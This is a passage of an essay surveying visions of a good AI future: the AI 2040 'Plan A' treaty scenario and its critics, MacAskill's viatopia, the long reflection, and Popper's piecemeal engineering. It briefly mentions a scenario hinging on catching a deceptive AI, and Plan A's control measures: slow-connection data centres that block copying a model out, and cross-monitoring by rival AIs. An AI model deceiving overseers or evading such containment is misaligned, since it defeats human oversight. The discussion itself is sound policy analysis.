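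Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they don't recommend this scenario as a roadmap. If two members of the committee had voted the other way, the company would have carried on at almost full speed. The plan also depends on catching a deceptive AI while humans can still understand its discoveries. It reduces the risk from the AI by concentrating power in a small group, some of whom fantasise about taking over the world.

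Even so, the scenario is more useful than a description of a happy 2045 because it shows several points where modest preparation could change the outcome. Legislators could protect whistleblowers, companies could arrange in advance for outside experts to join an investigation, and researchers could look for ways to keep AI reasoning readable.

### Plan A and its critics

*AI 2040* tries to avoid that concentration of power. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo lists four principles for it: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the arrangement reversible. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten how they fit together.

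The United States and China first take joint control of new chips and locate nearly all the existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. In the early 2030s they allow companies to build more capable AI, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts. Because they don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. The expert-level systems then work on making superintelligence safe.

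In the scenario, the economy grows so fast that a payment to every American citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

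The scenario makes the openly unrealistic assumption that America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interests, which includes trying to cheat. It therefore tests whether any American policy could work, but gives little evidence about whether America would adopt one.

The plan is detailed enough that critics have found specific faults in it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* focuses on a conflict between two of the plan's aims. The deal pauses improvements in dangerous software but lets the stock of computing power grow, because more computing power makes safer kinds of AI possible and lets people enjoy the benefits. Forethought calculates that the stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about 5 times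 as fast.

| If the deal collapses in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | A process that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | none | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625 | about 14 hours |

A deal that lasts ten years and then fails could therefore leave the world in more danger than no deal.

The planners anticipated this. In their scenario, the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheat's data centres. Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat, because a country that did so would lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here stop countries from punishing a cheat. They would also have to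 destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and by then those would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought tentatively prefers to limit computing power and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this turned out badly, but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips they already had. However, software is easier to steal, and the more efficient systems may reason in ways that people can't read. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

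Other critics question the plan's politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the plan's scenario, when a Chinese company makes a risky breakthrough in 2031, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. A government is unlikely to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they will resolve disputes. One of the planners replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt something better, and still considered the plan a significant improvement on the status quo. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A commenter on the AI Futures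 Project's announcement wonders why a frightened American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

These objections are serious, and they are also the best evidence for writing positive scenarios in this much detail. A general call for international cooperation would not have given anyone enough information to calculate how dangerous a collapse in 2033 would be.

### Working back from 2045

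Backcasting applies the same discipline to a single condition, and a reader can do it in an afternoon. One suitable condition from the contest rules is that in 2045 the United States, the European Union and China still have a steady balance of power, although AGI has existed for at least five years. The route below uses Kokotajlo's dates and proposals where he gives them, and assumes, for illustration, that Congress needs a year to pass a law and regulators need another to put it into effect.

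1. 2045: no power can use AI to dominate the others.
2. 2040: several countries have AI of similar ability. Nobody gained a decisive lead during the 2030s.
3. Early 2030s: the leading countries raise the capability of their AI at an agreed pace and can check on each other.
4. 2029: the United States invites China to match rules that American companies already follow. Kokotajlo now favours regulating at home first, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.
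5. End of 2028: those rules are in force. This is his median date for the full automation of AI research, after which a company might pull ahead too quickly for a law to catch up. One rule on his list would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.
6. End of 2027: Congress passes the law.
7. January 2027: a sponsor introduces the bill as a new Congress meets.
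8. December 2026: a legislator's office decides whether to spend its time drafting it.

The hope about 2045, which seemed remote, now requires a decision this month about someone's work. If full automation comes two years later than Kokotajlo expects, that decision can wait until the end of 2028.

Going forward through the steps shows what is missing. A fixed 20% share does not limit the speed of research if companies keep buying chips. Once their total computing power has grown tenfold, 20% of it is twice their entire total today. The bill would also need to cap the total or lower the share over time. Step 4 is doubtful too, because China might prefer to catch up while American companies slow down.

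Backcasting finds one route, but there may be others. The balance of power might survive without a treaty if AI advances more slowly than expected or if defence turns out to be easy. The legislator should therefore also ask whether the bill would be worth having in those cases. Whistleblower protection, another proposal on the same list, would probably be worth having.

### False confidence and salesmanship

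A detailed scenario can seem more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. If each of the contest's 48 events had a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole timeline would have about a 0.6% chance. A planner who forgets this may prepare for one future and be unprepared for the others.

This is a good reason not to treat a scenario as a forecast, but leaving out the surprises would not make it more realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* observes that a scenario in which nothing unlikely happens is even less likely. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they were not particularly attached to their story and invited readers to branch off wherever it first seemed wrong. According to Alexander, the Plan A team also considers its timetable provisional and would recommend going slower or faster if its calculations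 changed.

Mixing up predictions and hopes creates the more damaging kind of false confidence. The critic who objected to the lack of a decision procedure could not tell whether the planners expect their international consortium to make wise choices or only hope it will. This matters a great deal because the consortium's choices steer the whole of the 2030s. A writer could fix this by labelling each step as something that will probably happen anyway, something a named person has to decide, or something the writer only hopes for. Too many steps of the last kind would show that the route is incomplete.

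People also suspect that companies publish hopeful visions to sell their products. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* rejects the idea that Amodei's essay is just a pitch to raise more money, although it grants that money, fame and power play a part. Amodei has also written at length about the dangers of AI. But his motives matter less than the questions an AI company has reason to leave out, such as whether it should have to slow down, publish its research or let someone else control its systems.

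People with different interests can offer a positive vision for AI. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who spend most of their time arguing for reform of the AI industry, worry that scientists will give up on AI as a lost cause and leave its development to others. They want researchers to keep exposing harmful uses of AI and also promote uses that spread power more widely, such as translation for neglected languages and tools that help legislators consider many people's views. One reader dismissed this as a call for "more rose-coloured glasses", and their proposal does describe a direction more than a route. But Schneier and Sanders also ask for changes that AI companies would not choose for themselves, as does Plan A, which requires the companies to publish their research and accept a limit on what they may build.

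## The case for aiming at a good intermediate state

Anyone who describes a good future in detail may be wrong about what is good. Plato and many later writers designed ideal societies that now look quite dystopian, and our descendants may think the same of ours. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state instead. He calls it viatopia, a state from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. We can work towards such a state without knowing the destination, just as a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still see that a good education will help.

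*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), the forum version of the essay, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. By the figures MacAskill used to compare survival with flourishing, the expected value of today's world is about 8% of that guaranteed outcome's value.

Under this definition, a society with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, though few people would call it on track. For those who doubt that value can be measured in this way, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This alternative excludes the society with even odds of extinction and fits his analogies better.

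A commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The most promising answer is that viatopia, as a waystation, only needs things that are useful for many different ends, and people can look for those without agreeing on the ends.

### Things that serve almost any goal

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. He lists five, and the table shows why two people who disagree about the universe might both want them.

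| Societal primary good | For someone who wants flourishing people across the galaxies | For someone who wants most of the universe left wild |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | It pays for settlements | People don't need to exploit wild places to make a living |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | They make the journey possible | They show what is out there and how to protect it |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Rivals don't wreck what they are competing for | There is no scramble for territory |
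| Ability to gain from trade | She can give up some galaxies in return for permission to settle others | She can accept some settlements in return for permanent reserves |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Somebody survives to settle the galaxies | No runaway AI consumes the reserve |

But the second person has a reason to hesitate. Rawls's goods belong to individuals, who can use their wealth for their own ends, whereas a society's technology also helps one's opponents. She might prefer a civilisation that never learns to reach the stars. The prospect of abundance may persuade people who want resources for themselves, but not someone who wants nobody to use them. Low catastrophic risk is closer to a neutral good than advanced technology is.

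A rich and safe society could still choose badly, so MacAskill adds five conditions that would help it to steer:

- **A wide variety of futures remains possible.** Whatever people want, they lose if a rival's choice becomes permanent before they can achieve it.
- **People are able and willing to reflect on their values.** A religious believer and an atheist can both hope that honest reflection will bring others round.
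- **Better arguments win out over time.** Each side thinks it has the better arguments, so each has a reason to prefer debate to bribery or force.
- **Decisions give people as much as possible of what they value.** Minorities then have something to gain from taking part, even if they would lose every vote.
- **These arrangements are hard to overturn.** That protects everyone from whichever group happens to be strongest.

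These reasons are weaker for people who suspect they would lose a fair debate, or who are strong enough to win without one. MacAskill calls the list provisional. Mathers noticed that it doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill strongly favours spreading power widely. Some people who worry about existential risk want the opposite, because fewer powerful actors means fewer who could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill answers that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and that people who rise to absolute power tend to be worse than average. They also have no equals to challenge their ideas.

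### The long reflection and other versions

Several arrangements could count as viatopia, including Nozick's framework of communities that people are free to leave. Simon, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, proposed markets, with governments breaking up monopolies and taxing companies for the harm they do to others. Ord objected that even perfect markets only guarantee an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and one person could own nearly everything in such an outcome while billions stay poor. Reaching a good outcome might first require massive redistribution. Simon agreed that this mattered, but still thought it was better to start from existing institutions than from scratch.

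Another version is the long reflection, which Ord places after existential security and which MacAskill has also promoted. During this period, humanity would work out what the most flourishing society would be before making irreversible choices on a cosmic scale. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested in a research agenda quoted by MichaelA that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years.

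Estimates of how long the long reflection would take have since become much shorter. In *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 article in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. By 2026 MacAskill thought superintelligence might make the process quick, and Torges's impression is that people in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months.

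Torges thinks this confuses two activities, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact, and AI can greatly speed it up. People would need longer to digest the results, but they could choose to defer to systems that kept being right, much as they already defer to experts. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides.

Suppose an AI simulates a person's future reflection and tells her that, after enough thought, she would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal. Hearing this doesn't make her want it now, because only the experiences that lead there could do that, and she hasn't had them. The AI could also simulate different ways of reflecting that end in different values, and she would have to choose which to trust. She could hand the decision to an AI, but she would first have to choose whether it should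 act on her present values or on those she might eventually hold.

Learning alone would be enough if there are moral facts and understanding them overwhelmingly motivates people to act on them. Otherwise, Torges thinks people also need a process of becoming, which takes about as long as a human life, and arguably generations. AI can help as a mentor or friend would, but people can finish this process within months only by handing over nearly all of the reflection to AI.

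In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI once there are aligned, well-tested systems that change their priorities in response to moral arguments. In *For A Deep Reflection*, he suggests that AI might make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. He still wants the reflection to come before large-scale space settlement, because people who had reached the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them. One reader replied that every untested step of moral reasoning may contain a mistake, so people should reflect while they expand. The history of slavery partly supports this reader, since revolts, political campaigns and a civil war, as well as arguments, helped end slavery.

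Torges gives people who want the future to be their own choice a good reason not to hurry. People who mainly want the right decision, whoever makes it, have less reason to wait.

### Becoming safe without settling the future

The long reflection can start only once the world is safe, but making it safe may require permanent decisions. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from making a bioweapon could be very hard to dissolve. Settlements beyond Earth might protect humanity from a disaster here, but they would start dividing up space before anyone had worked out how to do so fairly. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker thinks people may be able to repair environmental damage but doubts they could undo some political reforms or technological changes to human beings.

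The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, objects more broadly that many small local choices push in the same direction and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that only an enormous effort could reverse. Because nobody decides on these changes, people can't prevent them simply by agreeing not to make them. Preventing them for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

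This is a serious problem for any plan to keep society unchanged for thousands of years, but less serious for a plan that restricts only a few especially consequential actions, such as sending probes to other stars, and lets ordinary life change.

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with small steps. The country that leads in AI might pause frontier development for one month, which it could probably do alone without losing its lead. If its leaders decided they needed more time, they could add another month, and later several more. They would make each decision with better information and better AI advice than anyone has now. Once human-level AI was aligned, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates would discuss the rights of AI systems and how to allocate outer space. If they weren't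 ready to settle these matters, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year.

MacAskill points out that dictators can use the same method. Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks leaders may already be able to achieve it. A temporary constitution that its drafters keep renewing could also lead to lock-in, so it matters who can refuse the next extension.

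### Who decides when to stop

If the convention requires a two-thirds majority for important decisions, no default for ending the reflection is neutral, because just over a third of the delegates can block any change to it. They could keep the reflection going forever if ending it required a two-thirds vote. If extending it required one, they could end it early, perhaps because they have ships ready to leave.

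The delegates could agree to continue as long as people were still changing their minds. But people may stop changing their minds because they have found a good answer, are bored, or are afraid to disagree.

Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, doubts that people could even agree on which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI may not help enough. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status but can't easily admit it. If he is right, better debating procedures won't be enough. He thinks solving these problems probably requires a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepts it.

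A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests never giving a final answer and keeping viatopia going "all the way down". This would work for laws, which people can keep revising, but not for space probes that are too far away to recall.

Keeping options open can also conflict with stability. In an interview with MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin observes that viatopia requires locking in an open-ended process without locking in any outcome. If lock-in is easy, a bad outcome can last as well as a good process, and if it is hard, neither is likely to last. MacAskill accepts this tension. His example of a stable but open process is the United States Constitution, which protects free speech and, at its best, lets the country experiment and adapt.

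The US Constitution shows how hard it is to design a process for making decisions without fixing some of the outcomes in advance. Its original text prevented Congress from banning the international slave trade before 1808 and barred amendments to that clause until then. The founders accepted these terms because they needed the slave states' agreement, and delegates to a global convention would face similar demands.

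### People who would rather not reflect

Many people do not want to spend their lives working out what is ultimately valuable. Stocker points out that a long reflection might suit philosophers but would force others, for the sake of people far in the future, to give up technologies they want. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a ban on interstellar settlement would eventually limit a society's resources.

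Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, argues that most people are content once they have enough, rather than trying to maximise anything, and that advanced AI could give them far more than enough. Arel would first meet everyone's basic needs and then offer an "existential compromise". People who want a modest utopia could keep it until the end of time, while others worked out what to do with the rest of the universe. Nobody would be allowed to leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until that work was finished and people could make an informed collective decision.

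Arel also hopes that AI companies will help, because many of their leaders signed principles in 2017 calling for AI to benefit everyone. That is weak evidence, since signing required little of them, and Arel acknowledges that competition may be pushing the companies away from that goal.

The compromise could make a long reflection tolerable for people who don't want to take part. It does less to restrain people who want more than their share, and Arel lists competing maximisers, human rivalry and impatience among the obstacles. If 99% of people are content to stay at home, the other 1% can still claim the galaxies unless someone stops them, and the contented majority may not care enough to do it.

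### A test: early claims in space

Suppose a legislator has to decide whether companies may claim resources in space. Some companies want the best sites on the Moon, and others may later want to own whatever star system their probes reach first.

Claims on the Moon would encourage investment and so contribute to abundance, but they could also shut out latecomers. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, another Forethought article, Jordan Stone estimates that if one country occupied the best orbits and lunar sites, a rival would have to pay about $49–73 billion more to build a comparable presence, or roughly 5–7% of a $1 trillion project. The damage looks recoverable, so the legislator could allow claims that expire after, say, 20 years. MacAskill's list supports this answer, but so would ordinary competition policy, and the list gives no guidance on how much openness to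 give up for faster growth.

A later expedition to the stars may never be able to overtake an earlier one. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely, though not certain, that the first to leave would gain a lasting advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he proposes allowing no settlement outside the solar system before 2100. He calls this "lock-out", a firm decision meant to keep other decisions open.

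Simon had asked what viatopia recommends that piecemeal problem-solving doesn't, and a ban on interstellar settlement is a clear answer. MacAskill objects that the piecemeal approach can't set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once. Settlement harms nobody today, so it would not appear on a list of urgent problems. Yet a ban would sacrifice very little while nobody can make the journey. It would delay people who want to fill the galaxies by only a few decades, and it would give people who want them left wild time to make their case.

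Enforcing the ban is harder. Stone estimates that setting up a system of orbiting interceptors, able to destroy rockets as they launch from today's sites, would cost about $150–390 billion. The United States could afford that, and could then enforce the ban on everyone or keep space for itself. Stone gives about an 85% chance that the first country to build up a large presence in space gains a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gains enough power to dominate everyone else. A legislator who wants to keep the future open should therefore prefer joint inspections of launch sites to interceptors that one country controls, even if inspectors would miss some launches.

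## The case for solving concrete problems one at a time

Most reformers start with harms people are already suffering, such as a disease or a corrupt court, whereas a ban on interstellar settlement would prevent a harm nobody has suffered yet. Many of these reformers succeed without any view of where society should end up. Karl Popper thought their approach was the only method of improving society that had ever really worked. He called it piecemeal engineering and defended it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote as his "war effort" against totalitarianism.

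### Popper's argument

Popper was arguing against what he called Utopian engineering, the view that you must know your ultimate aim before you can act rationally, so politicians need a blueprint of the ideal state before they do anything else. He found this idea attractive and thought its appeal made it more dangerous. He replied to it in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, and reused much of the wording in the book.

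Popper begins with the claim that people can agree about evils more easily than about ideals. Someone who is suffering can judge that for herself, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with her. Few people, if any, could judge whether a plan for a whole society would work, or how much suffering it would cause along the way. Popper therefore recommends fighting "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" instead of pursuing its greatest good (quoted in Cornelissen 2014, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*). Karnofsky's survey gives some support to Popper's first claim, since respondents liked "no one goes hungry" much more than any complete utopia.

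Popper next argues that people can test and correct small reforms. A reformer who changes only health insurance or the courts can see what happens and adjust the plan, and a mistake does limited damage. If she changes every institution at once, she can't tell which change caused which result. Utopians reply that small experiments are unrealistic, because we can learn little about a socialist country from a socialist village. Popper agrees about the village, but points out that a new tax or a penal reform is a small experiment within ordinary society. Engineers can design a whole factory in advance only because they have corrected many mistakes in earlier factories.

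Finally, carrying out a blueprint for all of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Rebuilding a society causes years of inconvenience, so its rulers have to ignore many complaints. They will miss reasonable complaints too, and won't find out whether their measures are working. The project will probably also outlive them. If their successors want a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices may have moved society away from it.

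These dangers come mainly from imposing a blueprint, and writing one is much safer. The AI Futures Project, for example, can't force anyone to follow *AI 2040*. Popper did not object to ambitious aims. In the 1940 lecture, he even wrote, during the Second World War, that setting up institutions to prevent international aggression was "not even a very difficult problem".

The limits of piecemeal engineering are also hard to define. Cornelissen points out that Popper rejected large-scale planning because the necessary knowledge did not exist "at present", which suggests that it might exist one day. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper distinguished piecemeal from Utopian engineers by their attitude. A piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while a Utopian has decided in advance that society needs complete reconstruction. By this standard, even a treaty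 between the United States and China on AI chips could be piecemeal, if they tried it for a year and were able to end it.

### Muddling through, small wins and protopia

Several later writers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann explained why people shouldn't expect a general solution to the dangers of technology, by which he mainly meant nuclear weapons and climate control. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can ban only the harmful ones for long. A lasting ban would have to be worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He concluded that the remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

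But von Neumann also warned that immediate successes could prove futile unless people considered the problems of later decades, and he expected the world to need new political institutions. He thought most first guesses about how technology would change politics were wrong. His own guesses about technology included that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably arrive about as soon, but seventy years later neither has happened.

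In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, because they can't list and rank everything they care about and then compare every possible policy. Officials with different values can therefore support the same policy for different reasons. In one of his examples, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Similarly, someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who worries about fraud could both support a law protecting whistleblowers.

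Lindblom also thought it mattered less if one official overlooked something important, because some other group would usually defend it. This is reassuring for farmers or car makers, who can lobby. But people who will live in 2500 can't lobby now, so their interests could go undefended for as long as officials muddle through.

In *Small Wins* (1984), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that people think less clearly and feel more helpless when they define a problem on a massive scale. He recommended looking for small wins, which are concrete, finished results of moderate importance. Campaigners for gay rights, for example, persuaded the Library of Congress in 1972 to stop classifying books about their movement under abnormal sexual relations and sexual crimes. This didn't end discrimination, but it was achievable, and Weick thought that such results attract allies and make further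 wins easier. He drew on research about stress and on a few campaigns, but did not compare a large number of campaigns to see whether those that sought small wins achieved more.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that small gains compound. In what he calls a protopia, life gets slightly better each year, even though new technologies create nearly as many problems as they solve. If the net gain is 1% a year, people are 2.7 times as well off after a century, whereas a net loss of 1% a year leaves them with 37% of what they had. Society can therefore improve greatly without aiming for a particular end state, as long as it avoids an existential catastrophe, from which it couldn't recover however many good years came before.

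### Abolishing smallpox without a picture of the year 2000

If these writers are right, the shortage of positive scenarios matters much less than it seems. The World Health Organization's doctors, for example, did not need to know what society would look like in 2000 to eradicate smallpox. The organization began an intensified campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and it declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

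The people running the smallpox campaign also learned as they went, as Popper would have advised. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. In eastern Nigeria, health workers didn't have enough vaccine, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. This worked, and the campaign used the method elsewhere.

This is a very good precedent for tackling a single disease, but a less helpful one for AI. Everyone agreed on the goal of zero cases, and doctors could check whether they had reached it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the world is safe from superintelligence. Doctors who lost control of an outbreak in one district could also try again in the next, but humanity may not get a second attempt after an AI takeover.

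Eradicating smallpox also created a new problem. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no immunity. Nielsen recalls that researchers accidentally made mousepox, a related virus, far more lethal, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox. Eradication was still clearly worth it, and later generations can deal with the new danger when it arises, if they have enough time.

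### The ranking objection

MacAskill doubts that people will have enough time to solve problems one at a time when superintelligence arrives. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, he grants that there is "a lot to be said in favour" of the piecemeal approach, but doubts that it can help people rank many huge problems at once. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and make everyone rich as soon as possible, or slow it down, to gain time for better security, wiser decisions and more cooperation. He fears that solving problems one by one might favour short-term gains at the expense of the long-term future.

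There is good reason to fear that Popper's method is biased towards short-term gains, because it relies on people who can report their own suffering. A patient with cancer can explain to a legislator why she needs a cure soon. But the people whom a slower AI transition would save from a catastrophe in 2035 don't know who they are, and people who don't exist yet can't complain at all.

A piecemeal engineer can still rank problems, because Popper told her to start with the greatest and most urgent evils. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will soon lead to treatments that save 20 million lives a year, so a one-year delay would lose 20 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, if the delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.5 percentage points, it saves 40 million lives on average, and slowing down is better. If it reduces the chance by only 0.1 points,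 it saves 8 million, and speeding up is better. The break-even point is 0.25 points. This calculation requires an estimate of the risk, but not a picture of the ideal society.

People need a wider aim when they disagree about whose interests count. At 0.1 points, someone who considers only people alive today will prefer to speed up, while someone who also wants to protect the billions who could live later will probably prefer to slow down. Popper's rule about urgent evils doesn't settle this disagreement, because people who never exist don't suffer. MacAskill's objection is therefore right about some of the most important choices, but too broad as a claim about ranking in general.

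Speed seems a more serious problem than ranking. Suppose a new law takes two years to show its effects, while AI changes enough every six months to make earlier evidence outdated. By the time legislators learn whether the law worked, the technology will have changed four times. They can still take small steps, but they can't learn from them quickly enough. Von Neumann asked in 1955 whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before, which is less reassuring if the next test is much faster.

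### Comparing two options without knowing the best

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that you can choose between two options without knowing what the ideal option would be. You can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Likewise, people who campaigned to abolish slavery knew that a world without it would be more just, even if they had no theory of a perfectly just world.

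Sen adds that knowing the ideal might not help you choose between the alternatives. Thinking the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture doesn't tell you whether to prefer a Picasso or a Dalí. You can't simply choose whichever is closer to the ideal, either. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like both better than a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than the white is.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who says we need a complete utopia before we can set priorities. It is weaker against MacAskill, who doesn't ask for a complete utopia either. It also works best for comparing final results, such as two paintings. A policy is usually a step towards something else, and the policy that is better in the short term may lead to a worse outcome later.

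The following example also uses invented numbers. Governments can move one row up or down each year, and the value column shows how good a year in each row is.

| Position | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 1. No limits on AI companies | 55 |
| 2. Few limits | 50 |
| 3. Today's rules | 40 |
| 4. Limits at home, no inspections abroad | 35 |
| 5. Partial international inspections | 60 |
| 6. Full inspections that rival countries trust | 90 |

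A government that always chooses the better neighbouring position will move from 3 to 2, because 50 is more than 35. It will then move to 1 and stay there, because 55 is more than 50. Each comparison is correct, but the government ends up further from position 6, which is worth 90. Position 1 is a local peak, a state that is better than its neighbours but worse than some state further away. To reach position 6, the government would have to accept a worse year at position 4, where limits slow medical research before inspections have made anyone safer.

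If governments can reverse their steps, they may eventually discover the mistake and go back. But if, without limits, one company becomes powerful enough to refuse inspections, governments can never do better than 55. Popper recommended small reforms because people can correct them, so irreversible steps are a problem for his method too. Refusing such steps, however small they look, would be consistent with his reasoning. For example, publishing the full contents of a powerful AI model takes only a moment, but nobody can recall the copies. But refusing to act doesn't always keep options open, because rival companies may take an irreversible step in the meantime.

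Sen's approach can handle the example if people compare whole routes instead of single steps. Over the next two years, removing limits gives 50 + 55 = 105, while working towards inspections gives 35 + 60 = 95. Over three years, working towards inspections gives the higher total, 185 to 160, and over five years the totals are 365 and 270. People can make this comparison without knowing what the best possible society is, or even whether any position is worth 200. But they need to know that position 6 exists and that position 4 leads to it. They therefore need a positive scenario for a few steps ahead, with a goal much more modest than utopia.

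### Nielsen's wise optimism

Nielsen tries to combine attention to concrete dangers with a much richer sense of what the future could hold. Like von Neumann, whom he quotes at length, he thinks technology's danger comes from the same power that makes it useful. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could help a doomsday cult. He worries especially about "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that a small group could follow to cause a catastrophe. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and sooner with superintelligence.

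He proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up both technological capabilities and safety. He disagrees with accelerationists who deny the risk and with pessimists who see no solution except stopping. He treats safety as something a society can supply too little of. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained more power to do harm, yet violence between people has fallen. One common explanation, which he takes seriously, is that better institutions and more cooperation increased the supply of safety faster than technology increased the danger.

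This suggests looking for places where society supplies too little safety, then fixing them. Markets pay for some kinds of safety but neglect or even work against others. Nielsen also considers how safety depends on conditions outside a technology's design. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and the effect of a missile shield depends on whether countries develop it before or after many of them have long-range missiles. A piecemeal engineer could work on any of these gaps in safety without a blueprint.

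Unlike Popper, Nielsen also asks people to put serious effort into imagining the distant future. His own sketch includes programmable matter, new kinds of consciousness and a "loving plurality of posthumanities". He admits that it lacks detail and says too little about how such a society would be organised. A more practical part of his approach is the "hyper-entity", his name for an imagined object or class of objects that people might one day create. Flying machines and the contraceptive pill were once hyper-entities, and a city on Mars still is one. Describing such an object can give thousands of people a shared goal, even when nobody knows how to build it.

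A hyper-entity is much narrower than a blueprint for society, but it can guide small steps. In the example above, somebody would have to describe a trusted inspection system before governments had a reason to accept the worse year at position 4. But Nielsen's main example of a successful hyper-entity is artificial general intelligence, so a vivid goal can also direct enormous effort towards something dangerous.

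Coceleration doesn't settle MacAskill's question of whether to wait if making a system safe takes five years and building it takes two. There may also be recipes for ruin against which no defence works. Nielsen accepts that suppressing the research that leads to them would probably be the only protection against some of these. That would require the kind of worldwide ban that von Neumann thought unenforceable. Such a ban would also be very hard to build up through small experiments, because a single country outside it could publish the recipe.

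## How concrete problems are chosen and tackled

Popper told reformers to start with the greatest and most urgent evils, but a team of five can't start on "the danger from superintelligence" until somebody reduces it to a project with a first task, a budget and a way to tell whether it worked. Four organisations have tried to do this, for AI or for science more broadly, and each had a different starting point.

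### Four ways to make a list

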